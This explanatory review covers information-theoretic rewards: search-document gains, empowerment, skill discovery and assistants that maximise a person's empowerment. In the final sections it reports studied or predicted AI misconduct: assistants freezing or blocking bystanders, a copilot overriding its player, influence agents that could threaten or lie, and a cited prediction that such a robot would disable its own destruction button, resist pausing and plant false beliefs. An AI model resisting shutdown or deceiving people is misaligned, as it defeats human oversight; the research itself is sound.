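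Liang and colleagues instead trained on several rewards at once. Adding a model of human preferences brought back richer scenes, and training on three rewards together still gave a GenEval score of 0.92. But shortcuts could dominate again if training continued long enough, so the researchers recommend stopping early. Their only evidence for the missing backgrounds is sample pictures, and they don't report how often the problem occurs.

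Entropy rose when PAPO models collapsed, but it is a poor way to detect collapse in flow-based image generators. *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (2026) explains that the noise added at each step in these generators has a fixed size, so the measured entropy stays constant even if the pictures all converge on one high-reward version.

### Measuring what a document adds

Search systems offer a way to stop stray text from earning the reward, which is to measure the probability of a known correct answer instead of the model's own output. If c is a set of retrieved documents and a* is the correct answer, the reward is

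log p(a*|question, c) − log p(a*|question, baseline documents)

A reward for reducing uncertainty might rise when a document makes the model confident in a wrong answer. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) distinguishes this from the reward it uses in training, which is based on the correct answer and falls in that case. In theory, a perfect reasoner never expects to become more uncertain by searching, but misleading documents can confuse a real model. The training reward discourages searches that return them.

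The choice of baseline documents matters as much as the choice of mask does in PAPO. *IG-Search* (2026) compares the retrieved documents with documents from searches for other, randomly chosen questions. An empty baseline did worst in its tests, mainly on questions that need several searches.

An empty baseline can reward documents that add no useful information. Suppose the model gives the correct answer a probability of 5% with no documents, 20% with random ones and 60% with the right ones. The increase to 20% might come only from the prompt having its usual length and format. Against an empty baseline, the reward for random documents would still be log₂(20/5) = 2 bits. Against a random baseline, it would average zero, and the reward for the right documents would be log₂(60/20), or about 1.6 bits.

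Fixing the answer doesn't protect the baseline if the model being trained supplies both probabilities, because the model can still increase its reward by predicting the answer less accurately from random documents.

*Dr. Free* (2026) uses a stricter baseline to reward a model for writing questions that need several searches. It compares the full set of evidence with the best shortcut, meaning the incomplete evidence that makes the answer most likely. Suppose the answer has a probability of 80% with two passages, 70% with the better one alone and 1% with neither. The two passages add only 0.2 bits over the better one, so the question hardly needs a second search. A baseline of no evidence would make the question appear to need both passages, because together they add 6.3 bits over that baseline.

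*Dr. Free* also ignores negative gains and caps the reward at 3. Beyond a certain point, a larger gap between the two predictions adds almost nothing to the reward, whereas PAPO's bonus keeps growing.

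## What do agents learn when rewarded for control over their surroundings?

Empowerment measures how much an agent's surroundings depend on what it does, whereas the rewards described so far measure how much a model's output depends on its input. Simulated robots trained on related rewards have learned to run, hop and do backflips without being given a task, but some of the skills they learned consist of falling over. Tiny effects can earn as much reward as large ones, as long as an observer can tell one effect from another. The methods that explore best therefore reward distance travelled or leave out part of the mutual information.

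### Counting the futures an agent can choose

*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) defines empowerment as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its sensors. A channel's capacity is the most information that can be sent through it reliably. Here the agent takes n actions and then reads its sensors, so empowerment is the maximum mutual information between the action sequence and that reading.

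If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results the agent can tell apart. Suppose an agent on a grid can sense its position and can either stay put or move one cell in any of four directions. On open floor it can reach five cells in one step, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. In a corner it can reach only three, so its empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits.

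The time horizon can change which position is best:

| Position | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 5 cells, 2.32 bits | 13 cells, 3.70 bits | 61 cells, 5.93 bits |
| Corner of a large room | 3 cells, 1.58 bits | 6 cells, 2.58 bits | 21 cells, 4.39 bits |
| Middle of a long corridor | 3 cells, 1.58 bits | 5 cells, 2.32 bits | 11 cells, 3.46 bits |
| One-cell alcove off a large room | 2 cells, 1 bit | 5 cells, 2.32 bits | 26 cells, 4.70 bits |

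The corridor beats the alcove over one step, but loses to it over five because the alcove opens onto a room.

Empowerment also depends on what the agent can sense. Klyubin and colleagues added a box that the agent could push around the grid. Next to the box, five-step empowerment rose from 5.93 to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent could now choose among about 220 combinations of its own position and the box's. When the agent couldn't sense the box's position, the box didn't increase empowerment.

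In a continuous world, a perfect sensor could distinguish infinitely many positions. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) adds noise to the sensor to keep the capacity finite, so the result depends partly on how precise the designer assumes the sensor is.

### Noise lowers empowerment

Suppose that on open floor each action works only half the time, and otherwise the agent lands on one of the five cells at random. The intended cell then has a probability of 0.6, and each of the others has 0.1. Given the action, 1.77 bits of uncertainty remain about where the agent will land, so its empowerment falls from 2.32 bits to 2.32 − 1.77 = 0.55 bits.

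If the landing cell is completely random, the agent still visits five cells, but its empowerment is 2.32 − 2.32 = 0. Randomness elsewhere, such as a lamp that flickers at random, doesn't raise empowerment either. The flicker makes the sensor reading more varied, but by the same amount whatever the agent does, so it adds equally to both terms and their difference doesn't change.

Other agents can be a source of noise too. *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* found that interacting with an agent whose behaviour is hard to predict lowers empowerment. Maximising empowerment therefore led agents to avoid collisions, although the reward had no term for collisions.

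When noise affects some actions more than others, finding the best way to choose actions usually takes repeated calculation. Salge and colleagues describe the standard algorithm, which starts with equal probabilities and repeatedly shifts probability towards the actions whose results have the highest average PMI.

### Control that serves no purpose

Empowerment measures what an agent could do, so an agent that maximises it looks for places with many options but need not use any of them. Maximising empowerment also gives it a reason to stay alive. Klyubin and colleagues point out that once a predator has eaten the agent, all its actions have the same effect and its empowerment is zero.

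Keeping options open can conflict with finishing a task. Salge and colleagues warn that an agent maximising empowerment won't seek a goal that leaves it with few options. For example, a robot that should park in a narrow charging bay would prefer the middle of the room.

Empowerment rewards control even when that control is useless. In a companion paper, Klyubin and colleagues imagine animals that live in complete darkness. If evolution maximised empowerment, it would tend to remove the animals' eyes. But if the animals could produce a flash of light that they could see, evolution would keep both the eyes and the ability to flash, even if flashing was useless.

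### Rewarding recognisable skills

Calculating empowerment exactly is impractical for a robot with many joints. Skill discovery instead gives the agent a random label and rewards behaviour that reveals the label. The best-known version is DIAYN, named after the paper by Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*. It works as follows:

1. The program draws a skill label z at random, with every label equally likely.
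2. The agent acts for a whole episode with that label as an extra input.
3. A second network, the discriminator, sees each state s and estimates the probability of each label, q(z|s).
4. The agent gets a reward of log q(z|s) − log p(z) at each step, and the discriminator learns from the correct label.

This reward comes from the mutual information between labels and states:

I(S; Z) = average of [log p(z|s) − log p(z)]

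The quantity in brackets is the PMI between a label and a state. The agent can't calculate p(z|s) exactly, so it uses the discriminator's estimate instead.

DIAYN avoids the spoiled baseline because p(z) is fixed. A bad discriminator lowers the average reward instead of raising it, so the average can't exceed the true mutual information. With 50 labels, the agent can earn at most log₂ 50, or 5.64 bits, per step.

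Fixing p(z) also departs from the definition of empowerment, which uses the most informative mix of labels. When Eysenbach and colleagues tried learning the mix, as an earlier method did, the effective number of skills fell to about a tenth. The program sampled the easily recognised skills more often, so only those got enough training to improve.

### Running, flipping and falling over

A tiny difference between states can be enough to identify the label. Suppose a robot has two skills and its posture wobbles with a standard deviation of about a millimetre. If it leans four millimetres left for one label and four millimetres right for the other, it earns more than 0.999 bits, almost the same as the 1 bit it would earn by walking ten metres left or right. Stretching the distances between states, like any relabelling of outputs, leaves the mutual information unchanged.

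Eysenbach and colleagues recognised this problem and added a second reward for acting as randomly as possible. Random movements hide small differences between skills, so the skills have to differ more to stay recognisable. But if the random movements grow to a centimetre, leaning four centimetres is again enough to tell one skill from another.

Simulated robots trained with DIAYN learned many substantial skills. A two-legged "half-cheetah" learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds and to flop onto its nose. A one-legged hopper learned to balance, hop and dive. A four-legged "ant" learned to jump and to walk in curves, but not in a straight line.

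The skills had mixed results on ordinary tasks. On the standard hopping task, some scored over 1,000 points, within the 1,000 to 3,000 range that algorithms trained on the task usually reach. Others fell over immediately and scored less than 100. On the ant's running task, no skill scored above 1,000, which is about the score for doing nothing.

The skills were still useful as a starting point. On all three robots, further training from the best skill was faster than training from scratch. A controller that switched between skills also learned to take the half-cheetah over hurdles and the ant through a series of waypoints. The ant did better when the discriminator was given only its centre of mass, because the discriminator could no longer identify a skill from leg positions.

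### Rewarding distance travelled

Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023) argue in *METRA* that mutual information methods often produce simple, static behaviours because mutual information does not account for the distance between states. Their method measures this distance by the number of steps needed to get from one state to another.

METRA learns a map φ that turns each state into a point, with the constraint that states one step apart lie at most 1 apart on the map. Each skill z is a direction, and the reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

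(φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

Over an episode, these rewards add up to how far the agent has moved across the map in direction z. A leaning pose that takes two steps to reach can earn at most 2, while a spot that takes 200 steps to reach can earn up to 200.

Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 earlier methods in five simulated environments. In two of these, a four-legged robot and a humanoid had to work from camera images alone, and only METRA discovered how to travel in different directions. DIAYN and a method that combined mutual information with an exploration bonus explored little of the space. Robots trained only to seek new states mostly moved chaotically, since a robot can keep finding new combinations of joint angles without going anywhere.

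The main measure for the walking robots was how many different positions they reached, which is close to what METRA rewards. METRA's skills were also the best or nearly the best on most later tasks, which is better evidence, although many of those tasks also involved travelling to a goal.

### Can mutual information do as well?

In *Can a MISL Fly?* (2024), Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues reply that METRA's success doesn't require abandoning mutual information. ("MISL" stands for mutual information skill learning.) They show that the objective METRA uses to learn its map is approximately a lower bound on mutual information. When they replaced that objective with a standard lower bound, the ant covered as much ground as before.

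They then built a simpler method, contrastive successor features (CSF), and tested it on METRA's five environments and one more, with ten training runs each. The tests covered exploration, reaching goals and controlling a robot by choosing among its skills. CSF performed about as well as METRA overall, though each did better on some tasks. For instance, METRA was slightly better at reaching goals with the humanoid.

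But the reward that trains CSF's behaviour isn't the full bound on mutual information. If d is the movement φ(s′) − φ(s), the full bound would give

d · z − log [average of exp(d · z′) over all skills z′]

CSF keeps only the first term, as METRA does. The second term acts as the baseline, and subtracting it reduces the benefit of moving further. Suppose there are only two skills, "left" and "right", on a one-dimensional map. A step in the correct direction then earns, in natural logarithms:

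| Length of step | Full bound | First term only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 5 |

The full bound levels off at log 2, which is 1 bit, because by then the direction is obvious. Without the second term, the reward keeps growing. An agent can't exploit this by stretching the map, because training limits the squared length of a step to 1 on average. (Zheng and colleagues measured 0.988 in a trained METRA model.)

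Restoring the second term stopped CSF from discovering skills in an experiment with the ant. Performance also collapsed with three other ways of scoring movements, even though each could be used to estimate mutual information. So mutual information seems good enough for learning the map, but these results support Park and colleagues' view that maximising it directly is a poor way to train the behaviour.

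### Choosing what to control

More recent work hasn't settled on one approach. *COLLIE* (2026) repeats the criticism that maximising mutual information can produce static behaviour, and lists dropping the second term among the remedies. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) builds on distance-based methods. *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning* (2026) instead keeps DIAYN's form of reward but uses several discriminators, each given a different part of the robot's observations. It also penalises bouncing, tilting and high torque.

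Using a distance measure still requires deciding which differences matter. *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (2025) compares the distance measures used in earlier methods. One used the straight-line distance between states, METRA used the number of steps between them, and a third used the distance in meaning between written descriptions of the states. Each favours different skills. Straight-line distance works poorly for camera images because a small change in lighting can alter more pixels than a walk across the room.

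Designers can also specify which parts of the surroundings a skill should affect. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) describes an earlier method, DUSDi, that rewards mutual information between a skill and chosen variables while penalising mutual information with the others. This separates relevant from irrelevant information, as in the dog breeds example. *Focused Skill Discovery* proposes a method with the same aim that also works with distance-based methods. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) instead uses examples of real movements to shape the space in which skills must differ.

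*UpSkill* applies skill discovery to language models, using a label to select how the model answers. It connects the mutual information between labels and answers to the chance that at least one of several attempts is correct. Varied wrong answers don't hurt performance on that measure as long as one attempt succeeds, whereas a robot that falls over when performing most of its skills may break.

### Influence on other agents

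*Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) rewarded agents for affecting what other agents do. After each action, the program estimates how the other agent would have behaved if the first had acted differently. The influence reward is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the other agent's predicted behaviour given the actual action and its average predicted behaviour over the alternatives. Averaged over many actions, this reward is the mutual information between the two agents' actions.

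Suppose an agent is equally likely to move or stay still. Its neighbour heads for some apples 90% of the time if the agent moves and 10% of the time if it stays still. Moving then earns the agent a reward of 0.53 bits. The reward would be the same if the two percentages were reversed, so that moving scared the neighbour away.

The researchers tested the reward in two games with five agents each. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone cleans a river, and in Harvest, they stop growing back if agents pick them too quickly. Agents were usually rewarded for both apples and influence. The table shows the total number of points each group earned from the game itself:

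| Training | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Apples only | 89 | 485 |
| Earlier method that penalises unequal rewards | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence predicted by each agent's own model of the others | 392 | 588 |

Every version of the influence reward beat training with rewards for apples alone, but none beat the earlier method in both games. The results come from the best settings found in a search, with five training runs each.

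In one Cleanup run, an agent rewarded for influence learned to move only when it was pursuing an apple, so a neighbour that couldn't see the apples could treat the agent's movement as a sign of them. In a separate test, an agent could free another from a box or eat apples. It opened the box in 88% of runs with the influence reward and in none without it, since a free agent's behaviour is easier to influence.

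Messages gave the agents a safer way to gain influence. The part of each agent that chose its actions learned only from the game's rewards, so training gave it no incentive to respond to messages that didn't help the agent. Agents that were influenced more by messages also tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. Jaques and colleagues caution that this may depend on agents meeting repeatedly, because a liar would eventually lose its influence but might succeed in a single encounter.

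Jaques and colleagues also warn that agents could influence each other through their actions in uncooperative ways. For example, an agent in either game can fine another 50 points, so threats could in principle earn an influence reward too. Influence can also be merely unhelpful. They describe an earlier video-game character that was designed to maximise its control over the player's next state and mostly stayed near the player.

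## Does maximising a person's empowerment serve that person, and those nearby?

An assistant that doesn't know what a person wants can be rewarded for increasing that person's empowerment, the range of things they can bring about, rather than its own. In small trials, rewards based on this idea helped people land a simulated spacecraft and produced a coding assistant that programmers preferred. But a person's empowerment includes options nobody wants, can fall when the person finishes a task, and doesn't measure effects on anyone else. In one set of simulations, assistants that maximised their user's empowerment reduced a bystander's empowerment in 27% to 56% of layouts. Assistants that tried to infer the user's goal did so in 49% to 96%.

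### Opening doors without guessing the destination

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that controls four doors. The person wants to go through door C, but a robot that guesses this goal wrongly might open B. Door A is too small for the person, and D leads to the same place as C. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment opens B and C, since A and D add no new destinations.

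They first tested the idea on a grid where a simulated person walks towards a goal and heavy blocks stand in the way. The assistant can move the blocks but can't see the goal. To estimate empowerment, it simulates 1,000 random futures and takes the logarithm of the number of different outcomes. The alternative, goal inference, starts with a list of possible goals and updates their probabilities as the person moves. These are the results when blocks surround the person on all four sides:

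| Assistant | Goals it considers | Person reaches the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal inference | Two, one of them right | 100% | 2.6 |
| Goal inference | Two, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Goal inference | Every cell | 50% | 2.3 |
| Empowerment | None | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on the real goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further clues. Maximising empowerment avoids this failure, but it takes nearly twice as long as goal inference with a short, correct list of possible goals.

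This calculation is too slow for training with real people, so Du and colleagues replaced it with the variance of the final positions in ten random simulations. The two measures can rank the same situations differently. Someone who can reach only two points, ten metres to the left or right, has 1 bit of empowerment and a variance of 100. Someone who can reach any of 21 points spaced a metre apart over the same distance has 4.39 bits but a variance of only 37. Gusts of wind would also raise the variance, even though the person doesn't control them.

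Twenty people then played Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft, with a copilot that could override their controls. The copilot couldn't see the landing site, but its training reward depended on landing there. Adding a small bonus for variance raised the success rate from 17% to 33%, mainly because the copilot learned to slow and steady the craft. Players also said this copilot made parts of the task easier. They reported more control, but that difference was no longer significant after correction for the number of questions asked. The trial tested empowerment only as an addition to a task reward.

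### Counting only what the person tends to do

Ordinary empowerment assumes the most informative mix of actions, even if the person would never act that way. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, instead use effective empowerment, which is based on how the person behaves:

effective empowerment = average of Σ δᵗ · I(Aₜ; S⁺ | sₜ)

Here Aₜ is the person's action at step t, sₜ is the current state, and S⁺ is the state at a randomly chosen later time. The discount δ is below 1, so later steps count for less.

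To estimate this, the assistant learns to predict later states both with and without knowledge of the person's action. Its reward is the difference:

log p(s⁺|sₜ, aₜ) − log p(s⁺|sₜ)

This is the PMI between the action and the later state, given the current state. For example, the assistant is rewarded for moving an obstacle if the person's next step then has more effect on where they end up.

Myers and colleagues prove that, over a long enough horizon, effective empowerment sets a minimum for the person's average reward. The proof assumes that every state is reachable and that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states. The guarantee therefore covers only an average over all these goals, most of which a real person doesn't have.

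They tested the method in Overcooked, a cooking game, with a simulated partner that imitates human players. Higher scores are better:

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

Effective empowerment did best in all three kitchens, though no real people took part. In two of the kitchens, AvE did far worse than an assistant acting at random, so a poor estimate of empowerment can be worse than no estimate.

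### Writing the predictable code

Ellis and colleagues apply effective empowerment to an assistant that suggests code while a programmer types. A long suggestion can contain a wrong assumption, which the programmer then has to find and fix. The assistant should therefore write the obvious part and stop when the programmer has a decision to make. Training works like this:

1. The program picks a random point in an existing piece of code.
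2. A language model calculates the probability of the code that follows, multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens.
3. The program keeps the longest stretch whose total probability is above a threshold, 2^(−η).
4. The assistant learns to write that stretch and then stop.

Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 95%, 90%, 97% and 30%. Their running product is 95%, 86%, 83% and 25%. At η = 0.32, the threshold is 80%, so the assistant learns to write three tokens. At η = 4, the threshold is 6%, so it writes all four and continues.

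The rule relates to empowerment because the mutual information between the next token and the later code can't exceed the entropy of the next token. Typing a predictable token therefore gives the programmer little influence over the program. But an unpredictable token can also be unimportant. For example, a variable's name may be hard to guess and make no difference to what the program does. The rule leaves such choices to the programmer along with the important ones.

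In the first test, the "programmer" was Gemma-3-27B, a language model that had also written the training code. It tackled 554 competition problems and could accept or reject each suggestion. The baselines were assistants fine-tuned to write the next 10 or 20 tokens and assistants with no fine-tuning. The table shows the percentage of problems solved:

| Assistant model | Empowerment rule | Next 10 tokens | Next 20 tokens | No fine-tuning |
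|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 17.8 | 10.1 | 8.6 | 9.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6 | 6.2 | 7.0 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.0 | 10.1 | 8.8 | 8.6 |

Choosing where to stop clearly beats stopping after a fixed length. The paper's summary gives an average gain of 192% over a fine-tuned baseline, but these figures imply about 117% over the 20-token version. The comparison doesn't include the simulated programmer working alone, so the assistant might have helped it or only hindered it less than the others did. With Llama-3.3-70B as the programmer, the rule still came first, but its lead over the best baseline for Qwen3-8B was only two percentage points, about one standard error.

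Eighteen people then tried two assistants for 15 minutes each, without knowing which was which. One used the empowerment rule with η = 4, and the other was the same model without fine-tuning, limited to 20 tokens.

| Measure | Empowerment rule | No fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| People who would rather use it | 14 | 4 |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
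| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

People preferred an assistant that interrupted less. The trial doesn't show that the empowerment rule was the reason, because it didn't include an assistant fine-tuned to make short suggestions of a fixed length. Ellis and colleagues also don't report whether people solved more of the problem.

What a person prefers after 15 minutes may be a poor guide to what serves them over months. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, warns that optimising for short-term satisfaction may encourage behaviour that undermines people's long-term empowerment. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues test for some of this behaviour directly in *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), for instance by checking whether a chatbot leaves important decisions to the user. They advise developers not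 to treat the result as a score to maximise.

### Options nobody wants

Suppose a control panel has four buttons, each of which brings a different meal the person might want. Another panel sets a lamp to any of 1,024 colours, but the person doesn't care about the lamp. The meal panel provides 2 bits of empowerment and the lamp panel provides 10, so an assistant that maximises empowerment installs the lamp panel.

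Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove a general version of this result. An assistant that maximises empowerment can choose an interface that serves no goal over one that lets the person attain every goal they might have. The problem also arises in simulations of random environments, not just in contrived cases. The measures they compared were correlated there, but agreed on the best state only about half the time.

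Effective empowerment removes part of the problem, since a lamp that the person never adjusts adds nothing to it. But it can't exceed the entropy of the person's actions. Someone who always takes the same route home has zero effective empowerment on the way, however many streets are open. An assistant could raise the measure by making that person hesitate or wander, which wouldn't serve them.

Another idea is to reward the mutual information between the person's goal and what happens. But relabelling the outcomes doesn't change mutual information, so the reward would be just as high if someone swapped the meals so that every button brought the wrong one. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues conclude that only a measure of how often people attain their goals can provide a guarantee, but they don't claim that this measure would be a safe objective by itself.

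### Finishing a task closes off options

A spacecraft that has landed can no longer go anywhere, so when Du and colleagues gave the variance bonus too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered instead of landing. The best weight in their simulations was 0.001, in a range up to 10. A small weight solves the problem only if the assistant is also rewarded for finishing the task.

Myers and colleagues raise the same objection with a more serious example. A couple who have a child have fewer holidays to choose from, but an assistant shouldn't try to stop people having children. Their method can't distinguish a commitment someone has chosen from a restriction someone else has imposed.

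The coding assistant largely avoids this conflict because its training never compares a finished program with an unfinished one. It only learns how far to continue the code it is given. But it lacks the long-term planning that lets an assistant clear a path several steps ahead.

### Assumptions about the person

All of these methods avoid guessing the person's goal, but they still need a model of what the person does. AvE assumes the person acts at random. The coding assistant relies on a language model's estimate of what a programmer would write, and that model isn't given the problem the programmer is solving.

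Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, include the person's mistakes in the measure. For each possible goal, they estimate the probability that the person would reach it if they tried. They square these probabilities, add them up and take the logarithm:

power = log₂ Σ P(goal reached)²

Squaring the probabilities favours reliable options. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes in all, has 0 bits, because the squared probabilities add up to 4 × (1/2)² = 1 and log₂ 1 = 0.

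Suppose a person picking from a menu is 20 times as likely to choose the item they want as any other particular item:

| Items on the menu | Empowerment | Chance of the right choice | Goal-based power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.32 bits | 83% | 1.80 bits |
| 19 | 4.25 bits | 53% | 2.40 bits |
| 100 | 6.64 bits | 17% | 1.50 bits |

Empowerment rises with every item added to the menu, whereas goal-based power peaks at 19 items. That peak depends on the assumed error rate. If the person is actually only five times as likely to choose the right item, the best menu has four items. A menu of 19 would then give them −0.16 bits, less than the 0 bits they would have with a single item. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce a convenient but inaccurate model of people, leading to "wishful thinking".

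### What happens to a bystander

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) adds a third party. Its simulations take place on a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes, where a user and a bystander each walk to a goal, earn a point, and get a new goal elsewhere. The assistant trains only to help the user.

They measure the bystander's effective empowerment over three steps and add it up over an episode, with a discount for later steps. The assistant disempowers the bystander if this total is lower than it would be with a reference assistant:

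disempowerment = bystander's total with the reference assistant − bystander's total with the trained assistant

The reference assistant acts at random. The study compares two training objectives and four sets of abilities, with 100 layouts for each set. The table shows the percentage of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander:

| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
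|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box, without a body on the grid | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

Goal inference harmed bystanders at least as often as maximising empowerment did, so knowing more about what the user wants doesn't protect anyone else. The difference between the two objectives could be due to chance in the first two rows, but it is far too large for that in the last two.

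Greater ability didn't always mean more harm. When the assistant no longer had a body, the rate fell from 56% to 31% for maximising empowerment but barely moved for goal inference, from 61% to 58%. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant that can move any box has more ways to empower the user without harming the bystander. Another possible reason is that an assistant without a body can't stand in anyone's way. They looked closely at the layouts with the most disempowerment and found a different mechanism for each set of abilities:

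- **Standing on the goal.** An assistant that could only push moved boxes towards the bystander's goal, then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. This happened when it maximised empowerment but not when it inferred the user's goal.
- **Blocking a gap.** An assistant that could push and pull arranged boxes into a narrow passage and stood in it. Not every training run produced this behaviour.
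- **Leaving the bystander trapped.** In one layout, the bystander started in a corner behind a box. The user's goal never appeared there, so the assistant had no reason to move the box.
- **Freezing.** An assistant that could freeze the bystander did so repeatedly when the bystander tried to move near the user.

The freezing result depends on how the assistant models the bystander. Yang and colleagues think that an assistant using goal inference treats the bystander's movements as noise that obscures the user's goal, and that freezing the bystander removes it. An assistant maximising empowerment has less to gain from freezing the bystander, because its calculation already assumes that the bystander moves at random.

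Whether leaving the box alone disempowers the trapped bystander depends on the reference assistant. It counts as disempowerment when the reference is a random assistant, which would sometimes free the bystander by accident. Compared with an assistant that did nothing, it would cause no loss.

These percentages don't estimate how often assistants would harm bystanders in ordinary shared spaces, because the program that generates the layouts starts the user in a confined spot beside boxes so that the user needs help. Rates near 50% are also hard to interpret. The definition counts any loss, however small, so an assistant that raised and lowered bystanders' empowerment equally often would score 50%. The 96% rate for freezing is much clearer evidence of harm.

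### Adding the bystander to the reward

Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They used 110 new layouts in which people had to collect a key before reaching their goal. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them, a much higher rate than in the main test.

In those 106 layouts, the joint reward increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of cases and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also reached more goals, but the user reached fewer. Someone still has to decide how much each person's empowerment should count, and the assistant has to know what every bystander can do.

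Maximising the sum of people's empowerment can also sacrifice one person for another. Suppose two people have two options each, so each has 1 bit of empowerment. If one person is left with one option and the other gets five, the total rises from 2 bits to 2.32.

Heitzig and Potham designed their objective to prevent this. If X is the effective number of goals a person can attain (the sum of squared probabilities above), the assistant tries to keep this total low:

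Σ 1/X^ξ, added over all the people

With ξ = 1, the value used in the paper, two people with two options each contribute 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If one of them is left with a single option, that person alone contributes 1, so the total stays above 1 and no gain for the other can make up for the loss.

The protection weakens as more people benefit. Three people with two options each give a total of 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.5. Leaving one with a single option and giving the other two five options each reduces the total to 1 + 1/5 + 1/5 = 1.4, so the assistant would do it. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) shows that, in general, the assistant won't take away one person's last binary choice to benefit k others, each starting with 1 bit, if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. Protecting that choice therefore requires ξ of about 10 when 1,000 others would benefit, and about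 20 when a million would.

The only experiment with this objective so far had one simulated person behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. Because it involved only one person, the experiment tested the measure of individual power but not the method for combining that measure across people.

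Heitzig and Potham also expect some less welcome behaviour. A robot that considers itself useful would usually disable a button that destroys it, because people would permanently lose its help. It would normally leave a pause button working, unless it predicted that people would press it too often or lose too much during a pause. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if those beliefs helped them coordinate.
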